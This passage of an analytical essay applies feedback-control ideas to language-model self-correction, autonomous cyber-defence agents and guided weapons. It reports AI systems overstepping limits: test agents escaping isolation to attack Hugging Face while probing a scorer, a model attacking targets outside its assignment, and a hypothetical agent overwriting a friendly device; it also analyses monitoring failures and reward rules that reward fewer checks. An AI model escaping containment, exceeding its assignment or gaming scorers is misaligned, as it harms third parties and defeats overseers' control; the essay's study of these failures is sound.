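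Accuracy improved substantially, but the tasks came from the researchers' own collection, and most contained a planted error of one of three types the system was designed to recognize. On MATH, a public collection of mathematics problems, accuracy rose less, from 51.8 to 59.6 per cent. The overshoot figures should be read with more caution, because they depend on the system's estimate of its own error and not on the true answer. If that estimate fell while the answer got worse, the result would still count as an improvement.

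Other studies of self-correction disagree, partly because they set different tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether it works depends on the task. A model can often check whether a paragraph contains a required word, but it may have no independent way to check a fact that it has wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) distinguishes between noticing an error, locating it and repairing it. It also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct, which might explain why a stronger model does not always gain more from reviewing its own answer. In the experiments of *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), self-correction helped both with and without outside sources, but the gains were steadier with outside sources.

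Outside feedback does not guarantee that a language model will correct its mistakes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to 10 attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, another model that had the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the solution. The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 per cent below the accuracy the researchers calculated they could reach by using all the feedback.

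The difficulty was clearest on multiple-choice questions. When a question has four options, learning that three are wrong is enough to identify the right one. But the models often returned to the same one or two options after being corrected. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors to resistance to feedback rather than to bad explanations. A model wrote those explanations, though, and some were faulty, so the calculated ceiling depends on judging which ones.

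Jiang, Liu and colleagues removed that uncertainty with mechanical checks. They asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words, certain words in certain positions, or a fixed number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. There were 480 cases for each of the three kinds of requirement.

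Average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for the small model Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0 per cent. Some language models can therefore use exact feedback almost perfectly, at least on short texts. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8 per cent, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B averaged 72.6 per cent.

The differences came from how the models turned feedback into changes as well as from the quality of their first drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, with the same target and number of attempts, Llama succeeded in 84.6 per cent of cases and Qwen in 15.8 per cent.

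In unsuccessful runs, the model often repeated one of its earlier texts exactly, and runs with such repetition were much less likely to succeed later. Jiang, Liu and colleagues then removed the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and feedback the same. This changed how often the models escaped from repetition but did not reliably increase their final success. The result bears on the recommendations in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* to monitor agents for loops and to clear old material from the context. A harness can easily detect an exact repeat but may still have no good way to get the model out of the loop.

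Agents that use tools must also handle useful feedback that arrives in an unexpected form. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), tools sometimes failed with a message telling the agent to try a different one, and the agents did not reliably find an alternative. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues hid complete solutions in the places where agents were working. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solutions in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used them in only 37 to 50 per cent of cases. The researchers took this as a lack of curiosity. But leaving a planted answer alone might also be the right thing to do in a test, so the figures do not show that the agents always missed its relevance.

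### How far the analogy holds

A thermostat's error is a number, so the controller can multiply it by a gain and tell from its sign which way to act. Writing a text of an exact length is similar. If a draft is 20 words too long and the model removes 10, it has corrected half the error. This let Jiang, Liu and colleagues plot each model's typical correction against the correction it needed. Their plots showed errors of gain in the ordinary sense, since Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked for a cut and add too few when asked for more.

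Most errors in an agent's work are not like this. The 2 kg test reports "expected 3, got 5", but the difference between those numbers does not reveal that someone wrote "less than 2". The number of failed tests is also an unreliable measure of how far the program is from working. A program that fails one test may need a complete redesign, and a good repair may break two other tests before the agent finishes it.

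The meaning of "overshoot" can shift. Wu and colleagues give the example of a shop that takes 20 per cent off a price and then another 15 per cent off the reduced price. The customer pays 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the original price, so the total discount is 32 per cent. A model first answered 35 per cent, and went back to that answer after a general request to reconsider. Wu and colleagues call this a classic overshoot. In a thermostat, overshoot means going past the reference. The model returned to its old mistake, and a remedy for true overshoot, such as a smaller correction, would not obviously help.

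The reference is also less definite than a dial setting, because a model has to interpret its goal from the same context that contains its past actions and their results. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the standing instructions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

Some apparent drift also came from unclear wording. GPT-5-mini did not meet its goal perfectly until the instructions stated that the budget it had to use in full included the shares the fund already held. Before that change, it may have been pursuing a reasonable interpretation of the goal. An observer who scored it against a different interpretation would have recorded an error that the agent could not detect.

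*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) starts from Wiener's loop but treats both the input and the reference as processes, so the reference is no longer a fixed value. A writing assistant, for instance, may have to show its user several sample sentences to find out what tone she wants, which creates a smaller feedback loop inside the main one. This seems to describe an agent better than a thermostat's dial does, but it gives up the simple subtraction of input from reference that made the thermostat easy to analyse. Schrills and Franke present their model as a guide for designers and say that nobody has yet validated it.

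Mathematical guarantees of stability seldom apply to language-model agents without a numerical error and a fixed reference. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) provided both by using eight questions with numerical answers. Ordinary software compared each agent's estimate with the correct value and calculated an adjusted estimate for the agent to adopt. By the usual calculation for a simple loop, any gain between 0 and 2 is stable if the comparison is immediate, but a five-step delay lowers the upper limit to about 0.285.

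But the calculation describes only the software. The language models received the adjusted estimate and passed it on, and some followed it more exactly than others. A proof about the whole system would need a limit on how far a model can depart from the estimate, and a few dozen observed runs cannot establish that limit.

Control theorists can answer part of this criticism. A language model outputs text, but each step inside it is a calculation on long lists of numbers, so they can treat the model as a *dynamical system*, one whose next state depends on its present state and its input. Nosrati and colleagues survey several ways to steer such a system. An engineer can search for a prompt that leads to a wanted result, edit the model's stored parameters, or adjust the numbers it computes as it runs.

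Some language models even have a structure that control engineers recognize. In its simplest form, a *state-space model* follows the equations

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·x(t) and y(t) = C·h(t),

where x is the input, h is the hidden state and y is the output. Engineers can then ask whether some series of inputs could bring the system to any chosen state, which they call controllability. They can also ask whether the outputs reveal the hidden state (observability), and whether small disturbances die away (stability). With fixed matrices A, B and C, they have standard tests for all three. Mamba, a language-model design from 2023, is based on such equations, but parts of its matrices change with the input, so the tests for fixed matrices don't apply directly.

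This is a good reply to the complaint that language models contain no quantities to control, but it does less to solve the problem of the reference. An engineer might prove that a model's hidden state settles after a disturbance without knowing whether the settled state leads to a correct repair of the postage program. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction settles across several tasks and kinds of model, but a model can also settle on a wrong answer.

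## Autonomous agents in computer networks

The "cyber" in "cybersecurity" comes from Wiener's *cybernetics* by way of science fiction. The novelist William Gibson coined "cyberspace" in a 1982 short story and made it famous in *Neuromancer* (1984), where it meant an imaginary landscape of data that people entered through computers. Journalists and officials later used the word for real computer networks and attached "cyber" to crime, war and defence. By then "cyber" meant little more than "to do with computers", and few people associated it with feedback.

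Some network defences work by feedback. A *cyber-defence agent* is software that detects and responds to network intrusions largely by itself. It measures the state of the network, compares it with the desired state and acts to reduce the difference. Some disturbances are ordinary faults, such as a broken cable, but others come from intruders who, like Wiener's enemy pilot, may change their methods once they see how the defender responds.

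### Why defenders want agents that act alone

NATO set up a research group, IST-152, in 2016 to study autonomous agents for military use. After the group's workshop in Prague, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) argued in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* that agents should react far faster than people can, because hostile software might otherwise do major damage or destroy the defending agents before anyone responded.

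Experts are also scarce. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, expected connected devices on a battlefield to multiply much faster than the specialists available to protect them. The crew of an armoured vehicle have other work to do, and an attack may confuse them. Paul Theron and colleagues, in a chapter of Jajodia, Cybenko and colleagues' *Adaptive Autonomous Secure Cyber Systems* (2020), give the example of false radar or satellite-navigation readings, which could lead operators to make mistakes.

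A company can send data from all its computers to a central office, where analysts look for intruders and repair the damage remotely. An army may be unable to do this because the enemy is jamming its radio links, or because a vehicle must stay silent to avoid revealing its position. If the vehicle has no crew, nobody on board can help either.

These arguments support different amounts of independence. Speed is a good reason to automate responses that someone can easily undo, but it does not show that software should delete files without permission. The communication argument supports more independence, since a person who cannot be reached cannot give permission. But it applies mainly to military vehicles and remote equipment, and much less to an office with analysts on site.

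### The IST-152 agent as a loop

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the group's design. A reference architecture is a common plan that different developers can follow so that their products work together. This one describes an agent that protects a single vehicle, vessel or drone on which hostile software may already have infected one or more computers. As far as Kott and colleagues knew, nobody had yet built an agent with all the abilities in the design.

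The loop starts with sensing. The agent collects network traffic, system logs, the results of file checks and information about its own condition. Doing this secretly is hard because hostile software on the same computer may notice the requests for data. Kott and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent that has to stay hidden take measurements only when it needs them. This creates a conflict that a thermostat does not have, since taking fewer measurements makes the agent harder to find but may delay its response.

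Hostile software can also feed the agent false readings, much as a faulty thermometer misleads a thermostat. De Lucia and colleagues propose running the agent on the same device but separating it in hardware from the operating system it protects. The agent could then inspect the files without relying on a system that the intruder might control.

The agent next works out the state of the network. Kott and colleagues define the current state as the distance between the world as it is and as it should be, which in control terms is the error. Military computers suit this method fairly well because their normal operation is often precisely defined. But unlike a difference in temperature, which is a single number, the error may combine a changed file, an unusual connection and a failed login, and someone has to decide how much each one matters.

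The estimate can also miss an intrusion. In one of the architecture's examples, hostile software spreads from a vehicle's main control computer to the system that manages its battle information, and then to its radio. The agent detects the first spread and the attempt to reach the radio, and both make it rate the control computer as more likely to be compromised. But it receives no information when the radio is compromised, so its estimate of the radio's state does not change.

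The agent then plans, using one function to list the actions possible in the present state and another to predict the states each action might lead to. Suppose the agent finds a changed system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission while a vehicle is in combat. It could do nothing, shut down the radio or shut down the whole computer system. Shutting down the radio might stop the intruder, but the planner may predict that it would also make a weapon malfunction.

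Repeating these two functions produces a tree of possible futures. If three actions are available at every step and each can lead to two different states, five steps produce 6⁵, or 7,776, possible courses of events. The agent therefore has to discard most of the tree without examining it. It then chooses the plan whose predicted results best match its goals, such as keeping the crew safe, protecting information and completing the mission. In an emergency it takes one of the first plans it finds. This speed justifies using an agent, but it leaves less time to discover side effects.

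After acting, the agent checks whether the action took place (execution monitoring) and what it changed (effects monitoring). Wiener's railway telltale provides only execution monitoring, since it shows that a switch has moved but not that the train is on the right track. A network agent needs both because it can delete a suspicious file and still leave the intruder in control.

Finally, the agent learns by recording its actions and observations in short episodes, giving each episode a value, and looking for successful episodes that resemble its present situation. Kott and colleagues sketch a simple way to calculate the value, although they warn that it is not really workable. Experts would score each observation by how strongly it suggested enemy activity, and the agent would add up the scores and treat the total as a penalty.

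This rule has a fault, because the agent could improve its score by looking for intruders less often. Suppose one agent checks its files, finds three signs of an attack and stops the attack, while another makes no checks and finds nothing. The second agent gets the better score. That agent resembles the program that closed complaints without solving the customers' problems.

The architecture leaves open how much an agent should learn during a mission. The safest version learns nothing and relies on what its developers installed. Another gathers information on enemy software but does not change its own behaviour. In the most flexible version, even the agent's goals and policies can change. De Lucia and colleagues warn that an agent might learn that requests to its commanders are usually fruitless and stop making them. In Wiener's terms, the duty to ask would need to be a constraint rather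 than a preference to prevent this.

Kott and colleagues do not mention Wiener or cybernetics. They derived the architecture from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, and their discussion of learning draws on reinforcement learning. The textbook lists control theory and cybernetics among the foundations of the field, which connects the architecture to cybernetics indirectly. Describing the agent in terms of reference, error and feedback is a later interpretation, but it fits well because the design includes a measured state, a desired state and a check on the results of each action.

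### What the agent may destroy

The agent may have to delete software or isolate it from the rest of the computer. The architecture limits such actions with rules of engagement, the military term for orders on when and how a force may act. These rules allow destructive actions only on the computer the agent runs on. The agent must also weigh the risks and benefits of an action before taking it, and may copy itself to another friendly computer only under exceptional conditions that people have specified beforehand.

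Kott and colleagues accept that this may not be enough. They write that an action may "break" the friendly computer, disable important software or destroy data. They say developers should try to reduce this risk, but in a war have to balance it against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. This argument is reasonable when the choice is between losing a computer and being hit by a missile. It is a much weaker argument for using the same agent in a hospital, where shutting down the wrong computer might endanger patients.

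An invented scenario by De Lucia and colleagues, reprinted in an appendix to the architecture, shows how difficult the limits are to apply. An agent called Blue-17 notices suspicious activity on its device and asks its command node for instructions. When no answer arrives, it asks two neighbouring agents. Neither replies, so it isolates the suspected software in a decoy system. It chooses isolation over deletion because it is not confident in its diagnosis and isolation is easier to undo.

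A reply then arrives from one neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid digital signature. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has compromised Blue-23 and overwrites it with a copy of itself. The episode takes about 28 seconds, though the times are illustrative.

Overwriting Blue-23 is a destructive action on another device, which the general rule does not allow. The exception for copying between friendly computers might cover it, but then the exception permits what the rule was meant to prevent. The diagnosis could also be wrong, because an invalid signature may come from a message damaged in transit rather than from an impostor, and the enemy in this scenario is interfering with communications. Blue-17 could ask for the message again before overwriting anything.

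If an agent needs approval from people at the command node when the link works but acts alone when it fails, an enemy who can jam the link can control whether people are in the loop. One remedy is for people to decide in advance which actions the agent may take when the command node doesn't answer. For example, they might allow it to isolate a program for an hour but not to delete it.

### When a false alarm feeds itself

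False alarms would be common even with an accurate detector, because most events in a network are innocent. Suppose a network has 10,000 events a day, 10 of which belong to attacks, and a detector recognizes 99 per cent of the attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent events. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, so about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real.

A false alarm may only waste an analyst's time if she has to approve the response, but an agent that acts alone can turn it into a disruption. De Lucia and colleagues warn that a false alarm could block communication that a military mission needs. The disruption can also cause more alarms.

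A company has 10 servers that share 600 requests a second equally, so each handles 60. Its defence agent treats a server as compromised if its traffic rises more than 10 per cent above normal, and isolates it from the network. The agent mistakes a harmless software update for an attack and isolates a healthy server. The other nine must then share its work.

| Servers isolated | Servers left | Requests per server each second | Rise above normal |
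|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 0% |
| 1 | 9 | 66.7 | 11% |
| 2 | 8 | 75 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 85.7 | 43% |
| 5 | 5 | 120 | 100% |

After the first mistake, all nine remaining servers cross the 10 per cent limit, which the agent classifies as a spreading attack. It isolates another server, which raises the traffic on the rest and seems to confirm the diagnosis. If nothing stops it, the agent will disconnect every server even though no intruder ever entered the network.

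The company designed this loop as negative feedback, since isolating an infected server should reduce abnormal traffic. But isolating a healthy server increases the abnormal traffic that the agent measures, so the feedback becomes positive. The detector correctly measures the rise in traffic, but the agent itself caused it.

Whether the mistake grows depends partly on the size of the network. Removing one of N servers raises the traffic on each of the others by 1/(N − 1). With 10 servers this is 11.1 per cent, which is above the limit, but with 12 it is 9.1 per cent, and the first mistake causes no more alarms. More generally, suppose that each wrongful isolation causes g further ones on average. If g is below 1, the expected total from one mistake is

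1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

With g = 0.5, one false alarm leads to two isolations in all, and with g = 0.9 it leads to 10. If g is 1 or more, only the number of servers limits the total.

The best remedy is for the agent to account for its own actions. After it isolates one server, it should predict that each of the others will handle 66.7 requests a second. If it compares the new reading with this prediction instead of the old normal of 60, the increase no longer looks like an attack. The IST-152 design could include this calculation in its existing components, because its planner already predicts the effects of each action and its effects monitor checks them.

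A company could also limit the damage from a wrong prediction by letting the agent isolate only one server every 10 minutes without a person's approval. This lowers the gain of the loop and gives people time to notice the mistake. The agent could then test its diagnosis by returning a small share of the traffic to the isolated server and watching it closely, much as Wiener's driver tests an icy road with small turns of the wheel.

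Each limit has a drawback when the attack is real, since an intruder may spread to several servers in 10 minutes. But without limits, someone who knew the agent's rule could imitate an attack on one server and make the agent disconnect the others.

Kott, Thomas and colleagues suggest having several agents vote on each action. If three detectors each raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of innocent events, and their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong on only about 0.7 per cent of those events. In the example of the 10 servers, however, voting would not stop the spread if all three detectors used the same traffic limit, because the same real increase in traffic would trigger a false alarm in all three.

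The agent's training should also discourage false alarms without encouraging it to ignore attacks. An appendix to the IST-152 architecture describes a simple agent that manages decoy servers and can call for help. One part of its reward, labeled "cry wolf", is the number of justified calls divided by the number of false ones.

Suppose two such agents each face 10 attacks. The first calls for help in nine of them and makes three false calls, for a ratio of 3. The second calls for help in only four and makes one false call, for a ratio of 4. The second gets more reward from this part of the formula, although it misses six attacks and the first misses only one. An agent that never makes a false call has no defined score, because the formula divides by zero. A better rule would penalize missed attacks and false alarms separately, according to the harm each causes.

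### How well such systems perform

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested whether automated systems could find and repair software flaws before anyone exploited them. For the final, the organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. DARPA announced the results in August 2025.

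Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. DARPA put the average time to submit a repair at 45 minutes and the average cost of a task at about $152. These are good results, particularly since the systems could find more than the flaws the organizers had designed.

Repairing a program is an easier control problem than fighting an intruder. The system can test a repair on a copy, discard it if it fails and try again, and the flaw doesn't change in the meantime. Kott and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2019, writing that their agent was meant to defeat hostile software inside a system, not to find and fix weaknesses as the entries in an earlier DARPA contest had done.

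Defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States organized the CAGE Challenges, which come closer to the IST-152 agent's job. In the second, held in 2022, each entry defended a simulated network of 13 machines for 30, 50 or 100 steps. The entry lost 0.1 points for every step in which the attacker controlled an ordinary computer, 1 point for a server and 10 points when the attacker disrupted the most important server. It could remove the attacker by restoring a machine to a clean state, but it lost 1 point for doing so because the restoration interrupted users' work.

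This scoring makes the penalty for a false alarm explicit. Suppose an alarm on an ordinary computer has probability p of being correct and the attacker would otherwise stay for T more steps. Ignoring any further spread, leaving the machine alone loses 0.1pT points on average, so restoring it is worthwhile only if pT exceeds 10. If the alarm is certain to be right, the attacker would have to stay for more than 10 steps. If only one alarm in 10 is right, the attacker would have to stay for more than 100, which is longer than the contest lasts. For a server the threshold is 10 times lower, so the agent should act on much weaker evidence.

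A team from Cardiff University won with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The result shows that software can learn a useful balance between intrusion and disruption in a small network. It is much weaker evidence about real defence, because the main opponents were two programs with fixed strategies. One went directly for the important server, and the other explored the network as it went. A defender could learn these strategies over thousands of games without either program adapting in response, so in Wiener's terms the programs were closer to the Augustinian devil than to the Manichaean one.

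The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested language-model agents as attackers in simulated networks. In September 2026, The Next Web reported the institute's results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

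The test took place entirely in simulation, and the figures do not measure how often the public version would behave this way. They also count only completed attacks, so part of the difference may come from skill, since the earlier model might have tried as often but failed more. The test is still a useful warning about boundaries, because an agent that gets better at reaching its goal may also get better at reaching things outside its assignment.

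### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

An independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, not to steal the answers.

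OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

A controller can fail because it has the wrong goal, it can act where it should not, nobody sees what it is doing, or correction comes too late. METR's finding about motive suggests the first of these, a wrong goal. OpenAI used the score to measure the agents' abilities, but the agents treated the scorer as something to investigate. The models that altered their programming tests behaved similarly, but this time the effects reached another company.

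About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, so unless their tasks were different, an interest in the score did not make an attack inevitable. The board may have created positive feedback, with each agent that joined encouraging others, but the number of messages alone is not enough evidence of this.

The boundary around the test, which OpenAI intended as what Wiener called a constraint, failed more clearly. Secure isolation would have protected Hugging Face by keeping even a badly directed agent inside the test.

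Observation also failed as a means of timely control. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers seven days after the attack ended and four days after the victim announced it. The dates do not show when anyone at OpenAI first saw something unusual.

More recording would not have solved this by itself. At 10 seconds each, reading all 70,000 messages and files would take a person over eight days without a break. OpenAI would have needed something simpler to watch, such as an alarm that sounded whenever an agent connected to a system outside the test. The alarm would also have stopped the agent until a person had checked it. Occasional false alarms would have been acceptable, since interrupting a test does much less harm than disconnecting a working server.

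The pause in August was a slower form of feedback. It could change how OpenAI trained and isolated later agents, but not undo what these agents had done. Of the four failures, the boundary failure seems to have mattered most to Hugging Face, because the company could not control the agents' goals or watch them before they arrived. Delayed observation then let the attack run for three days.

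## Feedback and autonomy in weapons

In January 1947, *The Atlantic Monthly* printed *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), a letter in which Wiener refused to give one of his papers to a researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company. Wiener had written the paper for the NDRC during the war, and he told the researcher to ask the government, which owned it.

### Why Wiener refused

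Wiener wrote that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain.

Wiener admitted that censoring his own ideas might sound arbitrary, since he had often complained about military secrecy. He answered, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate". He objected to officials deciding for scientists what they could share.

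Wiener knew that the refusal would not stop the project, because the researcher could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. He called it a protest for form's sake and sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make their own decisions. In *Pure Science*, an article in the American socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. He thought that some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but more consistent logic. The mathematics soon became easy to get anyway, because Wiener's main wartime treatise on prediction came out as a book in 1949.

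Wiener wrote that the practical use of guided missiles could only be "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and that they gave civilians at home no protection.

### Whether precision proved him wrong

The claim fitted Germany's V-2 rocket, the best-known missile of the time, but it was too sweeping even in 1947. The V-2 could hit a city but not a chosen building, and V-2s killed about 2,700 people in London. In September 1943, however, a German bomber had sunk the Italian battleship *Roma* with a bomb that a crewman steered by radio.

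Later weapons provide stronger counterexamples. Hundreds of American sorties failed to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam before a raid with laser-guided bombs succeeded in May 1972. Guided missiles also protect people on the ground by intercepting other missiles, a use Wiener had not considered.

Other cases support him, because a precise weapon can kill civilians when someone has chosen the wrong target. In February 1991, two American laser-guided bombs hit their intended target, the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which American officials believed was a military command post. By Iraq's count, the bombs killed more than 400 civilians.

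Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the objects an air force attacks are real military targets, and that an unguided bomb hits the object it is aimed at 30 per cent of the time. A guided bomb raises the hit rate to 90 per cent, but the share of attacked objects that are real targets stays at 80 per cent.

| | Bombs dropped | Military targets hit | Wrong objects hit | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
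| Unguided | 300 | 72 | 18 | 210 |
| Guided | 100 | 72 | 18 | 10 |

For the same military result, guidance removes 200 misses, any of which might have landed on a house, but the 18 wrong objects remain. Overall civilian safety also depends on how many attacks the air force makes. Wiener feared that missiles would encourage "the tragic insolence of the military mind", and a government that expects few misses may well order strikes it would otherwise have rejected.

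Wiener's claim fits long-range nuclear missiles best, since he described the guided missile as a supplement to the atomic bomb. A nuclear missile aimed at a city would kill civilians indiscriminately however well it was steered. He predicted that knowledge of a weapon makes its use practically certain, but this has not held for nuclear missiles, the weapon he feared most, because no country has fired one in war.

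### Guidance, selection and command

The Amiriyah bombing shows why a weapon system needs more than one kind of control. Such a system has at least three control loops, each with its own reference.

| Loop | What it compares | What it changes | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The weapon's path with a path that would hit | Steering | Fractions of a second |
| Selection | Objects in the area with orders on what to attack | Choice of target | Seconds to hours |
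| Command | The operation's results with its purpose | The orders, including whether to stop | Hours to months |

A homing missile closes the guidance loop. Many use a rule called proportional navigation, which relies on something sailors know: if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. The missile therefore steers to stop the line between itself and the target from rotating. Its sideways acceleration is

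a = N × V × ω,

where V is the speed at which the missile and target are closing, ω is the rate at which the line rotates, and N is the gain, usually between 3 and 5. If they close at 600 metres a second, the line rotates at 0.01 radians a second and N is 3, the missile accelerates sideways at 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity. The reference is a rotation of zero.

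Guiding a homing missile is a much easier problem than the one Wiener's wartime predictor had to solve. If the target's pilot turns after the launch, the line of sight from the missile to the aircraft begins to rotate and the missile responds. But the guidance formula doesn't include what the target is, so the missile will steer towards an airliner just as accurately as towards a bomber.

With an ordinary homing missile, a person selects the target before firing. An autonomous weapon brings target selection into the feedback loop as well. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at a radar that is transmitting.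 A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, can carry advanced electronics and still leave every decision about targets to its operator.

Selection by machine may not be a closed loop in the full sense. The Harpy compares a radar signal with a stored description and attacks if they match. If the radar is on a hospital roof, the weapon receives no measurement of that mistake, because the attack destroys it. The guidance loop will have recorded no error, since the weapon hit the radar. People have to make the correction, as part of command, by examining the damage and changing the orders for the next weapon.

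### Boyd's cycle and cybernetic warfare

John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of strategy, gave the most influential military account of such loops. He described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. Orienting means interpreting what is observed in light of experience, culture and training. Acting then changes what there is to observe.

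Boyd took one of his main examples from the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outperform the American F-86 in several respects, including climbing. But the F-86's pilot could see more from his cockpit, and powered controls let him switch manoeuvres more quickly. Boyd argued that a series of rapid changes left the MiG pilot responding to a manoeuvre the F-86 had already stopped making.

In Wiener's terms, this adds delay to the enemy's feedback. If a commander needs four minutes to complete the cycle and the battle changes every three, each of his orders responds to a situation that has passed. Boyd gave more weight to orientation than to speed, because a pilot who misunderstands what he sees will only make mistakes sooner by acting faster. People often leave this out and reduce his idea to the advice to go faster.

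Antoine Bousquet, a scholar of war and science, directly relates such ideas to Wiener in *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2009). He describes four periods in which armies took their model of order from a machine: the clock, the engine, the computer and the network. In the computer period, which he calls cybernetic warfare, American planners after 1945 treated war as a problem of information and control, and hoped that enough sensors, computers and central command could keep a battle predictable. Bousquet thinks Boyd belongs largely to the network period, because Boyd wanted forces to keep changing their own understanding and to confuse the enemy rather than hold the situation steady.

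The American programme Igloo White shows how cybernetic warfare could go wrong. From the late 1960s, aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Computers in Thailand analysed the signals and directed bombers to places where trucks seemed to be moving. In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards describes how the North Vietnamese set off sensors with tape recordings of trucks and with bags of urine, so that the bombers attacked empty jungle. The feedback loop was fast and its calculations may have been correct, but the North Vietnamese could choose what its sensors measured.

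### The Internet of Battle Things

*Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019), by Alexander Kott and Ethan Stump of the US Army Research Laboratory, forecasts an "Internet of Battle Things" in which sensors, vehicles, munitions and software would work with soldiers over a network. The forecast is broader than Kott's work on cyber-defence agents, which appeared in the same period. The paper does not cite Wiener, so reading it as cybernetics is a later interpretation.

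They expected enormous numbers of machines, perhaps millions of connected devices per square kilometre in a large city, including those of civilians and the enemy. Soldiers' attention, rather than radio capacity, might then be the scarcest resource, because useless information would do them more harm than good.

No commander could assign jobs to so many machines individually. Kott and Stump suggested letting each machine decide at random whether to join a task, with a probability based on the number required. If a task needs 20 drones out of 100, each could join with a probability of 0.2. On average 20 would join, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the number would usually fall between 12 and 28. The drones could then adjust the probability according to how many had joined, which would create a feedback loop.

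Kott and Stump were mainly concerned about the enemy, which they expected to jam the links among machines and between machines and people, plant hostile software, and feed the machines false information. Machines would have to learn from a few examples, some of them planted to mislead. Kott and Stump thought this was far beyond the artificial intelligence of the time.

They also expected people to lose much of their control. Soldiers would find the machines' actions hard to explain, and direct control would be impossible or limited to decisions about particular destructive acts. But they assumed that people would still control munitions. That assumption depended on armies complying with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They warned that nobody could predict what other countries would decide.

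### Drones that finish the attack themselves

The war in Ukraine has confirmed the part of the forecast about jamming. Both armies use small drones that a pilot flies through a video link. The link often fails near the target, where jammers are strongest and the drone drops too low for a clear radio signal.

Engineers responded by automating the last stage. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it. Software then tracks the vehicle in the image and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the pilot fails. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown ones. At those rates, a unit needs between one and two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

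The number of such drones has grown quickly. In July 2025, Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. Bondar's success rates warrant some caution because they summarize reports from people who build and use the systems, not a controlled comparison.

These drones use feedback to guide themselves, but a person chose the target vehicle. Kott and Stump had expected the battlefield to require machines that learned and reasoned about a changing world. A cheap program that follows a patch of an image proved useful much sooner.

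Even this limited automation reduces human control, because an operator who has lost the link to the drone cannot call off the attack. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, about the flight time of an anti-aircraft shell in the Second World War, and it keeps going even if an ambulance stops beside the target in that time.

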